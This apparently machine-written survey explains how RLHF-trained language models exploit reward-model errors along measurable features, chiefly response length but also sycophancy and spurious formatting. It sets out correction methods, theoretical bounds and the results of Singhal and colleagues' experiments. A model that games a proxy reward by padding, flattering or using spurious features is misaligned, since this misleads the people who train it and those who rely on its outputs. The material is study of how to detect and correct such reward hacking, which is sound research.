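# Correcting reward-model error along known directions such as response length

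## Reward models, optimisation and error along a direction

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive, and training requires scoring far more responses than people could read. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and the reward model learns from their choices. The developers then train a language model to produce responses that score highly.

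The true reward is the quality people want, which nobody observes directly. The reward model's score, the proxy reward, stands in for it. Where the two differ, training pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model overrates. Some of these errors follow a feature that anyone can measure, and the best-known such feature is length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that length accounts for much of what RLHF gains. An error along a known, measurable feature ought to be easier to correct than one nobody has described, though the correction can leave some error behind.

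### Learning a score from comparisons

Each item of preference data holds a prompt x, the response an annotator preferred and the one they rejected. To turn such choices into scores, developers nearly always assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard form. If r(x, y) is the score of response y, then

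P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, so equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability of the choices people made. In practice, the network is a language model with an added linear layer that converts its last internal state into a single number.

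The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine how high the scores for that prompt should be overall. Comparisons also don't record why an annotator chose a response. If annotators pick the longer response more often than not, a network can fit their choices better by giving longer responses higher scores, whether the annotators preferred the length itself or something that tends to accompany it.

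### Three ways of using the score

The language model in training is called the policy, and the fixed model it starts from is the reference policy. In the reinforcement-learning route, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left alone, this would carry the policy into text unlike anything the reward model saw in training. Developers therefore maximise

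average proxy reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so a small β allows strong optimisation.

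This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues restate from earlier work:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(score/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. Real training only approximates this optimum, but most theory about reward-model error starts from it because it shows how a given error would change the policy.

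Best-of-N samples N responses to a prompt from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without training the policy. The conventional formula for the resulting divergence from the reference policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16 and 8.0 for N = 8,192. Researchers like the method because they can adjust the amount of optimisation by changing only N.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the separate reward model. They rearranged the equation for the optimal policy to express the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving a loss that trains the policy directly on preference pairs. The ratio of the two policies' probabilities still defines an implicit reward, which can have the same errors as an explicit one.

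### Over-optimisation

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a three-response example that shows how a useful proxy goes wrong. The reference policy gives two ordinary responses a probability of 0.49 each and a third, odd one 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy is 0.6 times quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. Suppose, to have figures to work with, that the spurious score is 0 for the ordinary responses and 1 for the odd one. The proxy rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Under the reference policy, proxy and true reward correlate at 0.82, which looks like a good reward model. The formula for the optimum gives the rest:

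| Penalty strength β | Probability of the odd response | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no optimisation | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, optimisation mostly moves probability from the second response to the first, and true reward improves. Later it moves probability to the third, and true reward ends well below where it began. Proxy reward rises throughout. Over-optimisation is the period when proxy reward rises but true reward falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurements of it, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and smaller proxy models trained on its labels. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in RLHF,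 DPO and selection among samples.

More preference data postpones the fall in gold reward, but it takes a lot of data to postpone it much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached with N up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly in line with the square root of log M, which increases by a factor of only 1.4 over the whole range. In the simplified model behind their law, no method of using the comparisons can beat that rate. But the model treats the qualities of different responses as unrelated, so it leaves out general knowledge of what a reward model tends to overrate. A correction that uses this knowledge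 might achieve what would otherwise take far more labels.

Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks every response correctly, so best-of-N does no harm at any N. Gao and colleagues show that when true reward and error are independent and normally distributed, expected true reward keeps rising with the proxy, but by a smaller amount. With equal variances, it rises half a point for each point of proxy reward. The falls they measured must therefore have come from noise with a different distribution or from another kind of error. So the size of the error matters less than how it relates to the responses that optimisation selects.

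### Splitting the error

For an error that partly follows a measurable feature, it helps to write

proxy reward = true reward + a·φ + e.

Here φ is the measured feature, such as the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), a is an unknown coefficient, and e is all the error nobody has described. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use a similar equation, in which the score is a calibrated reward plus a bias that depends only on a characteristic such as length. This bias can follow a curve, whereas a·φ is a straight line. Their equation has no separate e, so any other error stays inside what they call the calibrated reward.

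In the formula for the optimum, each of the three terms becomes a factor that multiplies a response's probability: exp(true reward/β), exp(a·φ/β) and exp(e/β). If a is 0.01 points per token and β is 0.5, and one of two equally good responses is 200 tokens longer, the length term alone multiplies the odds of the longer one by exp(4), about 55. Halving β raises that factor to about 3,000. A smaller β also amplifies the third term, but nobody knows which responses that term makes more likely.

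Much can be proved about an error confined to a known feature φ, but knowing φ does not determine a. The obvious way to estimate a is to regress proxy reward on length, but the resulting slope is the sum of a, any slope of true reward on length, and any slope in the remaining error e. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that, for any two lengths, the true rewards of the responses are equal on average. Where longer answers really are better, that assumption fails and the estimate of a is too high.

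The estimate also depends on the responses used to compute it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define a reward model's reliance on a set of features as the coefficients of the best linear fit over a fixed collection of responses, and they stress that a different collection gives different coefficients. An optimised policy writes different responses from those used to fit the correction.

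### Spurious and partly informative features

How much of the slope a correction should remove depends on the feature. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. They cite an audit of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely available reward model, in which responses with triple spaces between words scored higher although a separate language model judged them worse. Triple spaces are a nearly pure example of a spurious feature. They don't help readers, so a correction can safely remove the whole reward for them.

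Length, the feature most people want to correct, is different because it is partly informative. A longer answer may be longer because it covers more, and Singhal and colleagues allow that length can be a legitimate optimisation target. Some of the slope on length therefore belongs to true reward, and only the excess is a·φ. Removing the whole slope would make the reward model underrate thorough answers. The right amount of correction presumably also varies with the prompt, since a proof needs more words than the name of a capital city. A single coefficient cannot express that variation, and whatever it misses goes into e.

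### Two senses of "direction"

Researchers use "direction" of error in two senses, which lead to different corrections. In the first sense, a direction is a feature of the text, the φ in the equation. To correct for length, for example, one counts the tokens and subtracts a multiple of the count from the reward model's score, without using the model's internals.

In the second sense, a direction is a vector in the reward model's internal activations, the numbers from which the final layer computes the score. Lamparth and colleagues test a method that collects long and short responses to the same prompts, averages the last internal state over each group, and takes the difference between the two averages as the length direction. It then removes each state's component along that direction before the final layer.

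The vector only estimates where the network represents length. If long responses in the sample were also more confident or more heavily formatted, the difference of averages includes those traits too, and the correction removes some of their effect. A token count measures only length, but subtracting it can still remove credit for qualities that correlate with length. Below, "known direction" means a feature of the text unless activations are specified.

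### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

A common check for length bias is the correlation between score and length. Researchers can compute it over all responses together (pooled) or among responses to the same prompt (within-prompt), and the two can have opposite signs. Take a simple question and a hard one, with three responses each:

| Prompt | Lengths in tokens | Proxy rewards |
|---|---|---|
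| Simple question | 50, 100, 150 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Hard question | 350, 400, 450 | 6, 5, 4 |

Within each prompt, the correlation between length and score is −1, and the shortest response always scores highest. Over all six responses the correlation is +0.79, so the reward model seems to give longer responses higher scores. The pooled correlation is positive only because the hard question has longer responses and higher scores.

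The within-prompt correlation is the one that matters for optimisation. Best-of-N chooses among responses to one prompt, the KL-regularised optimum redistributes probability among them, and the two responses in a preference pair also share a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding to the scores an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy. Subtracting four points from the score of every response to the hard question lowers the pooled correlation from +0.79 to −0.26 but leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

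A correction that targets the pooled figure can therefore make the error worse. In the example, the pooled slope is about 0.011 points per token. Subtracting it reduces the pooled correlation to zero, as intended, but changes the slope within each prompt from −0.020 to −0.031. If the three answers to each question were equally good, the reward model already scored short responses too highly, and the correction increases that bias.

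Real reward models show this gap between pooled and within-prompt correlations. Lamparth and colleagues measured five uncorrected reward models on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The correlation between reward and length had an average size of 0.316 when pooled across prompts and 0.103 within prompts. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, the within-prompt correlation was slightly negative, at −0.061.

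## Theory: what knowing the direction of the error makes possible

Suppose for the moment that length accounts for the whole error, so that the term e is zero and

proxy reward = true reward + a·φ,

where φ is the number of tokens. Averaging both sides over a trained policy's responses, doing the same for the reference policy, and taking the difference gives

proxy gain = true gain + a × (change in average length).

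Anyone with the reward model can measure the proxy gain and count tokens, so only *a* is missing. A developer can either estimate *a* and subtract the error, or keep average length unchanged so that *a* no longer matters. The algebra and numerical examples for these two remedies follow from the equation above and do not come from a published paper.

### Subtracting the error

Suppose training raises average proxy reward by 1.2 points and average response length by 80 tokens. If a is 1.0 point per 100 tokens, the extra length accounts for 0.8 points of the increase, so two thirds of the apparent improvement is error and the true gain is 0.4 points.

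To estimate a, the developer can collect pairs of responses to the same prompt that differ by 200 tokens and are equally good on average. The average difference in proxy reward within the pairs then comes from length alone. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, their average over 400 pairs has a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05 points per 200 tokens, or 0.025 per 100 tokens. The estimated true gain in the example is then 0.40, with a standard error of 0.02. The two responses in a pair may differ in quality. As long as these differences average out across pairs, they only add to the scatter.

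If the direction of the error is unknown, a gain in proxy reward doesn't determine the change in true reward. Suppose proxy reward equals true reward plus an error e about which nothing is known. A proxy gain of 1.2 is then consistent with a change in true reward of 1.2, 0 or −5, because e could have changed by 0, 1.2 or 6.2.

Knowing the direction also makes additional data more useful. A hundred times as many pairs would cut the standard error of *a* to a tenth, whereas the best gold reward in Aouad and colleagues' experiments rose far more slowly with the number of comparisons. These are different quantities, but the correction requires estimating only one number, while a general reward model has to learn the quality of every kind of response.

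The developer needs a more precise estimate of a when β is smaller. Subtracting an estimate â leaves an error of (a − â)·φ, which optimisation amplifies like any other error. When a was 1.0 per 100 tokens and β was 0.5, an extra 200 tokens multiplied the odds of an equally good response by 55. If â is off by one standard error, 0.05 points of error remain over those 200 tokens, and the factor falls to 1.1. At β = 0.05, the same remaining error gives a factor of 2.7. To keep the factor the same when β is halved, the developer needs an estimate twice as precise, and so four times as many pairs.

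### Holding length fixed

If the trained policy's responses are as long on average as the reference policy's, the length term is zero for any value of a, so the proxy gain equals the true gain. The developer does not need to know a, or even its sign. The equality holds for every policy with that average length, so among these policies, the one with the highest proxy reward also has the highest true reward.

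In practice, the developer could subtract λ·φ from the score and adjust λ until average length stops changing. This correction has the same form as the first remedy, but λ is not an estimate of a, because it offsets everything that pushes length up, including any real benefit of longer answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out a published version of this remedy for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Their feature is 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it does not. They consider all policies that endorse it no more often than the reference policy does, and prove that exactly one of these is closest, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF optimum. Subtracting a penalty from the score of every agreeing response produces that policy. With β as the strength of the KL penalty, the formula for the penalty on prompt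 x is

λ(x) = max{ 0, β · log(m₁/m₀) },

where m₁ is the average of exp(score/β) over the reference policy's agreeing responses and m₀ is the same average over the others. Suppose agreeing responses always score 1 point higher, β is 0.5, and the reference policy agrees 30% of the time. Ordinary RLHF would raise agreement to 76%, and a penalty of 1 point brings it back to 30%. If the reward model already favours corrections strongly enough, the penalty is zero and agreement can fall.

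Shapira and colleagues left tests of this minimal penalty to future work. They note that a separate penalty for each prompt would require a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so they derive a single penalty that holds agreement fixed only on average. The penalty also depends on a detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, which is not a risk with token counts.

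The same paper gives a formula for how far any feature will drift without a correction. For a given prompt, the change in the feature's average equals its covariance with exp(score/β) under the reference policy, divided by the average of exp(score/β). When optimisation is weak, the change is approximately the feature's covariance with the score, divided by β. To test the prediction, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each prompt and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

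Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring responses dominate the weights exp(score/β), and the drift can reverse direction. A within-prompt correlation of zero between score and length therefore prevents length drift only while optimisation is weak. To hold length fixed, a developer has to set λ for the β in use.

Matching the reference policy's average length removes the length error from the proxy gain only if the error is linear in length. Suppose the reward model wrongly adds one point to any response over 400 tokens. The reference policy always writes 300 tokens, and the trained policy writes 100 tokens half the time and 500 the other half. Both average 300 tokens, but the proxy gain includes half a point of error. To exclude any error that depends on length, the trained policy's whole distribution of lengths has to match the reference policy's.

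Length also has to match on each prompt, because the coefficient a may vary between prompts. If responses grow by 100 tokens on a prompt where a is 2.0 per 100 tokens, and shrink by 100 on a prompt where a is zero, average length over the two is unchanged but the average proxy gain is 1 point too high. One way to get an exact match is to draw a length from the reference policy's responses to the prompt, then pick the highest-scoring of several responses of that length. The responses being compared then have equal length, so any error that depends only on the prompt and the length cancels.

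Holding length fixed prevents the policy from learning a better length. If the reference policy writes 300 tokens where a good answer needs 400, the trained policy will also write 300, however hard the developer optimises.

### Which remedy loses less

A simple model puts a figure on that price. Suppose that length under the reference policy has a normal distribution with standard deviation s, that each unit of length is really worth b points, and that the rest of a response's quality has nothing to do with its length. Judge each policy by its true reward minus β times its KL divergence, and compare it with the best policy that perfect knowledge of the true reward would give. The losses are:

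| Correction | Loss | With a = 1.0, b = 0.3, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | a²s²/(2β) | 1.00 |
| Holding the distribution of length fixed | b²s²/(2β) | 0.09 |
| Subtracting an estimate â | (a − â)²s²/(2β) | 0.0006 if â is off by 0.025 |

In the figures, length is in units of 100 tokens and s is one unit. Subtraction does better exactly when the error in â is smaller than b, the real value of length.

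For a purely spurious feature such as triple spaces, *b* is zero, so holding the feature fixed loses nothing, and no estimate of *a* could improve on it. For a partly informative feature such as length, a good estimate of *a* helps, but an estimate that is off by more than *a* itself is worse than none.

In this model, regressing proxy reward on length gives a slope of a + b. Subtracting the whole slope leaves only the part of quality that is unrelated to length, so optimising the corrected reward produces the same policy as holding length fixed. Where longer answers are better, the kind of correction that Huang and colleagues use therefore gives up the real gains from length, though no one decided that it should. The model also omits any remaining error that is correlated with length, which either remedy could make worse.

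### Why preference data do not reveal the coefficient

Annotators' choices depend only on the sum of the real improvement from extra length and the points annotators add for length itself, so no number of comparisons can separate the two. If an extra 100 tokens makes answers 0.9 points better and annotators judge without bias, a is zero. If the extra tokens make answers only 0.3 points better but annotators add 0.6 for length itself, a is 0.6. The annotators make the same choices in both cases, and the same reward model fits those choices.

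Lamparth and colleagues describe the difficulty in causal terms. Length contributes directly to quality, but it is also associated with hedging, sycophancy and padding, which have their own effects. Corrections built on regression coefficients do not separate these effects, so they call such corrections "associational". To isolate the effect of length itself on the true reward, a researcher would have to change length while holding the other features fixed, or assume that certain features are independent of one another. Preference data alone do not justify those assumptions.

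Matched pairs avoid the problem only if a person or model that doesn't share the length bias can certify that the longer and shorter responses are equally good. Suppose the longer responses in the 400 pairs above are half a point better and nobody notices. The estimate of a is then 1.25 per 100 tokens, ten standard errors too high, and the true gain appears to be 0.2 instead of 0.4. Collecting more pairs would reduce the standard error without correcting this bias.

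An intervention would take one response and change its length. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call a reward model counterfactually invariant to length if its score would have been the same had the response been longer or shorter. They admit that such counterfactual responses are very hard to write, for example the version of a length-100 response that would have had length 50. Cutting a response usually removes content, and padding it usually makes it worse to read, so quality changes along with length.

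Wang and colleagues therefore train for a weaker property, that scores have the same distribution at every length. They say that this condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a reward model adds 1 undeserved point per 100 tokens, and the long responses in a dataset happen to come from weaker writers and are worse by the same amount. Average scores are then flat across lengths, but a policy could still gain points by adding words. If the long responses are better instead, forcing scores to be independent of length removes credit that those responses deserve.

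If certain causal assumptions are true, a training method can provably remove the influence of features such as response length on the labels. Lamparth and colleagues give the example of a method that adds pairs in which one response was written for a different prompt, and labels that response the loser. The proof assumes a particular causal diagram and that the off-topic response always loses.

Sycophancy is an easier case than length here. Shapira and colleagues analyze only prompts in which the user's belief is false, so agreeing is wrong by definition and any reward for it is bias. No comparable fact determines how long an answer should be.

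### Errors of unknown direction

When the feature behind an error is unknown, theorists have to make assumptions about the error itself, such as how often extreme errors occur or how large the error is on average. These assumptions give weaker guarantees, and several of the best-known results are negative.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose the error makes proxy reward heavy-tailed under the reference policy. Then however high a target we set for proxy reward, and however small a KL divergence from the reference policy we allow, some policy meets both requirements. If the true reward is light-tailed, it can hardly rise when the divergence is close to zero, so nearly all of the gain in proxy reward is error. This result holds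 even if the error depends on the true reward.

The reason is that a policy can produce extreme errors with very little KL divergence. Suppose errors above t occur with probability 1/t³. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in one of every 100 responses gains at least 10 points, for a divergence of about 0.15. A policy that produces errors above a million in one of every 100,000 responses gains at least as much, for a divergence of about 0.0003. A KL penalty cannot prevent this, because it depends on how much the probabilities change and not on how large the errors are. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training would usually find them.

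Kwa and colleagues prove that average true reward at the optimum grows without bound as β goes to zero if the true reward and the error are both light-tailed, the error is independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. This happens because, under independence, the factor exp(error/β) in the formula for the optimum does not affect how true reward is distributed. The argument needs an optimum to exist at every β, which requires tails that fall faster than any exponential, as those of a normal distribution do.

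Independence between the error and true reward is essential. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, and its error is light-tailed. But very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, because these are far more common than responses good enough to score as high without error. They say that the average true reward of responses above a rising threshold tends to 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because the better mediocre responses need a smaller error to pass the threshold. In either case, the average levels off as the threshold rises.

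They also found that the scores of two open reward models were broadly consistent with light tails. An adversarial search for high-scoring token sequences found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would have gained about 0.02 points for a divergence of 13. They suggest that the over-optimisation Gao and colleagues measured came from dependence between error and quality.

A length error of the form a·φ cannot be heavy-tailed, because responses have a maximum length, but it can still be large. With a limit of 2,000 tokens and a = 1.0 point per 100 tokens, the error can reach 20 points. At β = 0.5, an error of that size multiplies a response's odds by exp(40).

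A small average error gives little protection either. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues, a bound on a reward model's expected error does not in general guarantee low regret, which is the gap between the true reward a policy achieves and the best it could have achieved. An example, not from that work, shows how this can happen. One response in a thousand has a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 4, and all the others have 0 for both. The average error is only 0.005 points, but at β = 0.5 the optimal policy produces the bad response three times in four. If the error had followed a known feature, its average size would not have mattered, because subtraction removes large and small errors alike.

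Some errors are omissions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a proxy that increases with some of the attributes people care about and ignores the rest, while all the attributes compete for limited resources. If optimisation converges, it drives every ignored attribute to its minimum. Subtracting the effect of a measured feature cannot restore an attribute that the proxy never included. Overcorrecting for length can also create an omission. If the correction removes all credit for thoroughness, and thoroughness competes with something the reward model still rewards, optimisation can increase the reward by reducing thoroughness.

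### Guarantees from correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as optimisation that leaves a policy with less true reward than the reference policy. It proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, assuming only that proxy and true reward have a known correlation r > 0 over what the reference policy does. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. The bound depends on the proxy gain and on the chi-squared divergence between the optimised and reference policies. For single responses, this divergence is the average of (probability ratio − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. It grows much faster than KL when a policy makes rare responses common.

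Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumption and solve for the worst true reward that fits it. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let G be the proxy gain. Their bound is

true gain ≥ r·G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²),

for any policy that only produces responses the reference policy could also produce. The bound is easier to understand if one writes the true reward as r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder W, which is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. Nobody knows what W is, so the bound assumes that the policy has moved along it in the worst possible way.

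The next table applies the bound to policies produced by an ordinary KL penalty when proxy reward is normally distributed, in which case χ² = exp(G²) − 1. The last column gives the true gain if W could be measured and its average had not changed. The figures are calculated from the formula and are not results from either paper.

| Proxy gain G | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.95 | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.8 | True gain if W is unchanged, r = 0.8 |
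|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | −0.30 | −2.63 | 1.6 |

Even with a correlation of 0.95, the guarantee disappears before the proxy has risen by two standard deviations. For their RLHF experiment, Liu and colleagues set r to 0.4, and at that value the guarantee for these policies never exceeds about 0.06. They train directly on the bound, which finds policies with better guarantees. But when the only error is a·φ, W is just a combination of proxy reward and length. A developer who knows a can then measure how far the policy has moved along W instead of assuming the worst case.

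Liu and colleagues also have a variant that uses known features. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of listed features with unknown, non-negative weights, and searches for the worst weights that fit the correlation. This rules out many implausible true rewards, so the worst case can only improve. In their traffic and pandemic simulations, the variant performed best under the worst reward of this form. It did worse when the evaluation used features missing from its list. They did not run it on RLHF, where their proxy and true reward each consisted of a single feature. The variant needs a complete list of what people value, which is a much stronger requirement than knowing a feature that the reward model over-rewards.

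The worst-case approach also works with a known error feature, though their paper does not make this argument. Suppose matched pairs show only that a lies between 0.5 and 1.5 points per 100 tokens. For the policy with a proxy gain of 1.2 and 80 extra tokens, the true gain then lies between 0 and 0.8. A cautious developer would subtract 1.5 points for every 100 tokens added and add back only 0.5 for every 100 removed. The wider the range for a, the more any change in length counts against a policy. If a could be any number, only policies that leave average length unchanged would have a guaranteed minimum gain. A cautious developer who knows the direction of the error but nothing about its size would therefore hold length fixed.

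## Measurements of how far training exploits length

How much these remedies could help depends on how much of the improvement from training comes from length. At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that length confounded their comparisons of summary quality, so they also reported results adjusted for it. According to OpenAI's own account of the project, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, people rated the trained model's news summaries above human-written reference summaries even after controlling for length.

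In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) reported correlations of 0.18 to 0.39 between reward and length for three ordinary reward models. They then tried to reduce these correlations with a second model that absorbs the effect of length. They also trained a policy, with and without a KL penalty, to summarise Reddit posts. Removing the penalty lengthened the summaries from 51 to 220 tokens, and GPT-4 judged the longer ones better only 42% of the time.

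### Splitting the gain in reward

Singhal and colleagues estimated in 2023 how much of the gain from training comes from length, which a correlation does not measure. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO in three settings. In WebGPT, people had compared long answers to open-ended questions. Stack used technical questions from Stack Exchange and counted the answer with more upvotes as preferred. In RLCD, a set of conversations, a language model wrote both responses in each pair under different instructions, for example to be unhelpful. The instructions determined which response counted as preferred, and nobody judged the responses.

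The researchers sorted responses from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and measured how much average proxy reward changed within each bucket. The average of these changes, weighted by the number of responses in each bucket, estimates the gain at equal length. The rest of the gain comes from the shift to longer responses. Suppose the starting model usually writes 100-token responses, which score 1.0, and rarely writes 200-token responses, which score 2.0. If the trained model always writes 200 tokens and scores 2.1, it has gained about 1.1 points, but only 0.1 of that at equal length.

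| Setting | Average tokens before and after PPO | Gain in proxy reward | Gain at equal length | Share due to longer output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 47% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 73% |

The WebGPT figure is uncertain because the trained policy's responses were so much longer than the starting model's that few buckets contained both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with β tripled to 0.12, which held WebGPT responses to about 120 tokens. The gain was then much smaller, at 0.20 points, and length accounted for about 85% of it. In the other two settings, length's share was 43% for Stack and 81% for RLCD. Stack's share is probably the lowest partly because its starting model already wrote close to the length limit, so the policy could gain little by writing more.

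These figures are all shares of proxy reward, so they don't measure how much of the improvement was false. In WebGPT, the policy gained about 0.80 points from 130 extra tokens, or roughly 0.6 points per 100 tokens. That slope includes both undeserved reward for length and the real value of longer answers.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what a response contains:

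reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |.

The reward peaks at 1 when a response has exactly L tokens and falls as the response gets shorter or longer. With L set to 156, as in WebGPT, a response of 78 tokens scores 0.5. They compared the resulting policy with ordinary PPO and with keeping the longest of eight responses sampled from the starting model. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared each policy's responses with the starting model's on 500 prompts per setting. The table gives the win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets.

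| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as the learned reward model in every setting. The simulated annotators may favour length, a risk that Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but this could explain only part of the result. In WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight samples was longer than what the length-trained policy wrote, yet it did not win significantly more than half the time. Removing the KL penalty in those two settings also made responses longer but lost most of the improvement.

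They hypothesize that the KL penalty stops the policy from using repetitive filler, which is improbable under the reference policy. The policy then has to reach the target length by adding description, which improves its answers. If they are right, length can be a useful training signal as long as something else keeps the text natural. The comparison also suggests that the learned reward models are weak. In WebGPT, a policy trained with a reward model learned from nearly 20,000 human comparisons had a win rate only two points above that of a policy trained on a token count.

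### Evidence that the reward model is the source

Longer outputs could come from the reward model or from the algorithm that optimises against it. To find out which, Singhal and colleagues first changed the algorithm. They tripled β, rescaled the rewards, left long outputs out of the updates, and subtracted a penalty for length. In some of these runs, proxy reward never rose. In every run where it did, responses still became longer than the starting model's, though usually by less than under ordinary PPO. The proportion of the reward gain due to length also stayed roughly the same, which suggested that the reward model was the cause.

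They then examined the reward models and the preference data. In the table, accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. The correlations are computed within each prompt, over eight responses.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
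| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing the data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing the data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

In WebGPT, the longer answer won only 55.7% of comparisons, but the trained reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. The model was only about six percentage points more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

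To balance the data, the researchers discarded pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer and the shorter response won equally often. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was barely more accurate than chance, so without balancing it had apparently learned little besides length. Stack gives the clearest evidence that the reward model causes the lengthening. There, the reward model kept some accuracy after balancing, and the policy trained against it wrote responses averaging 148 tokens, down from 203 before training. The simulated annotators preferred these responses to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time.

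Balancing hardly changed the correlation in RLCD, so an uneven count of long and short winners cannot be the only cause. To look for another, Singhal and colleagues recorded the reward model's margin on each pair (the score of the preferred response minus that of the other) over several passes through the data. Most margins stayed close to zero, meaning that the model learned little from those pairs. Where the margin was large, the longer response usually had the higher score, even when the annotators had preferred the shorter one. The researchers concluded that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer response wins, may disproportionately influence what the model learns.

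A weaker correlation did not reliably lead to shorter outputs. In another run, the researchers added pairs in which an off-topic response always lost. In RLCD, this lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43 without reducing accuracy, but the policy trained against this reward model still wrote 112 tokens on average, versus 94 under ordinary PPO.

Two further experiments also suggested that PPO itself was not causing the longer responses. DPO lengthened responses in all three settings, for example from 100 to 164 tokens in WebGPT. When the researchers trained a reward model on harmlessness judgements, its scores had a within-prompt correlation with length of about −0.3, and PPO did not lengthen the responses. Short refusals are often harmless, so shorter responses tended to be preferred in this data. The direction of the length effect evidently depends on which qualities are preferred in the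 data.

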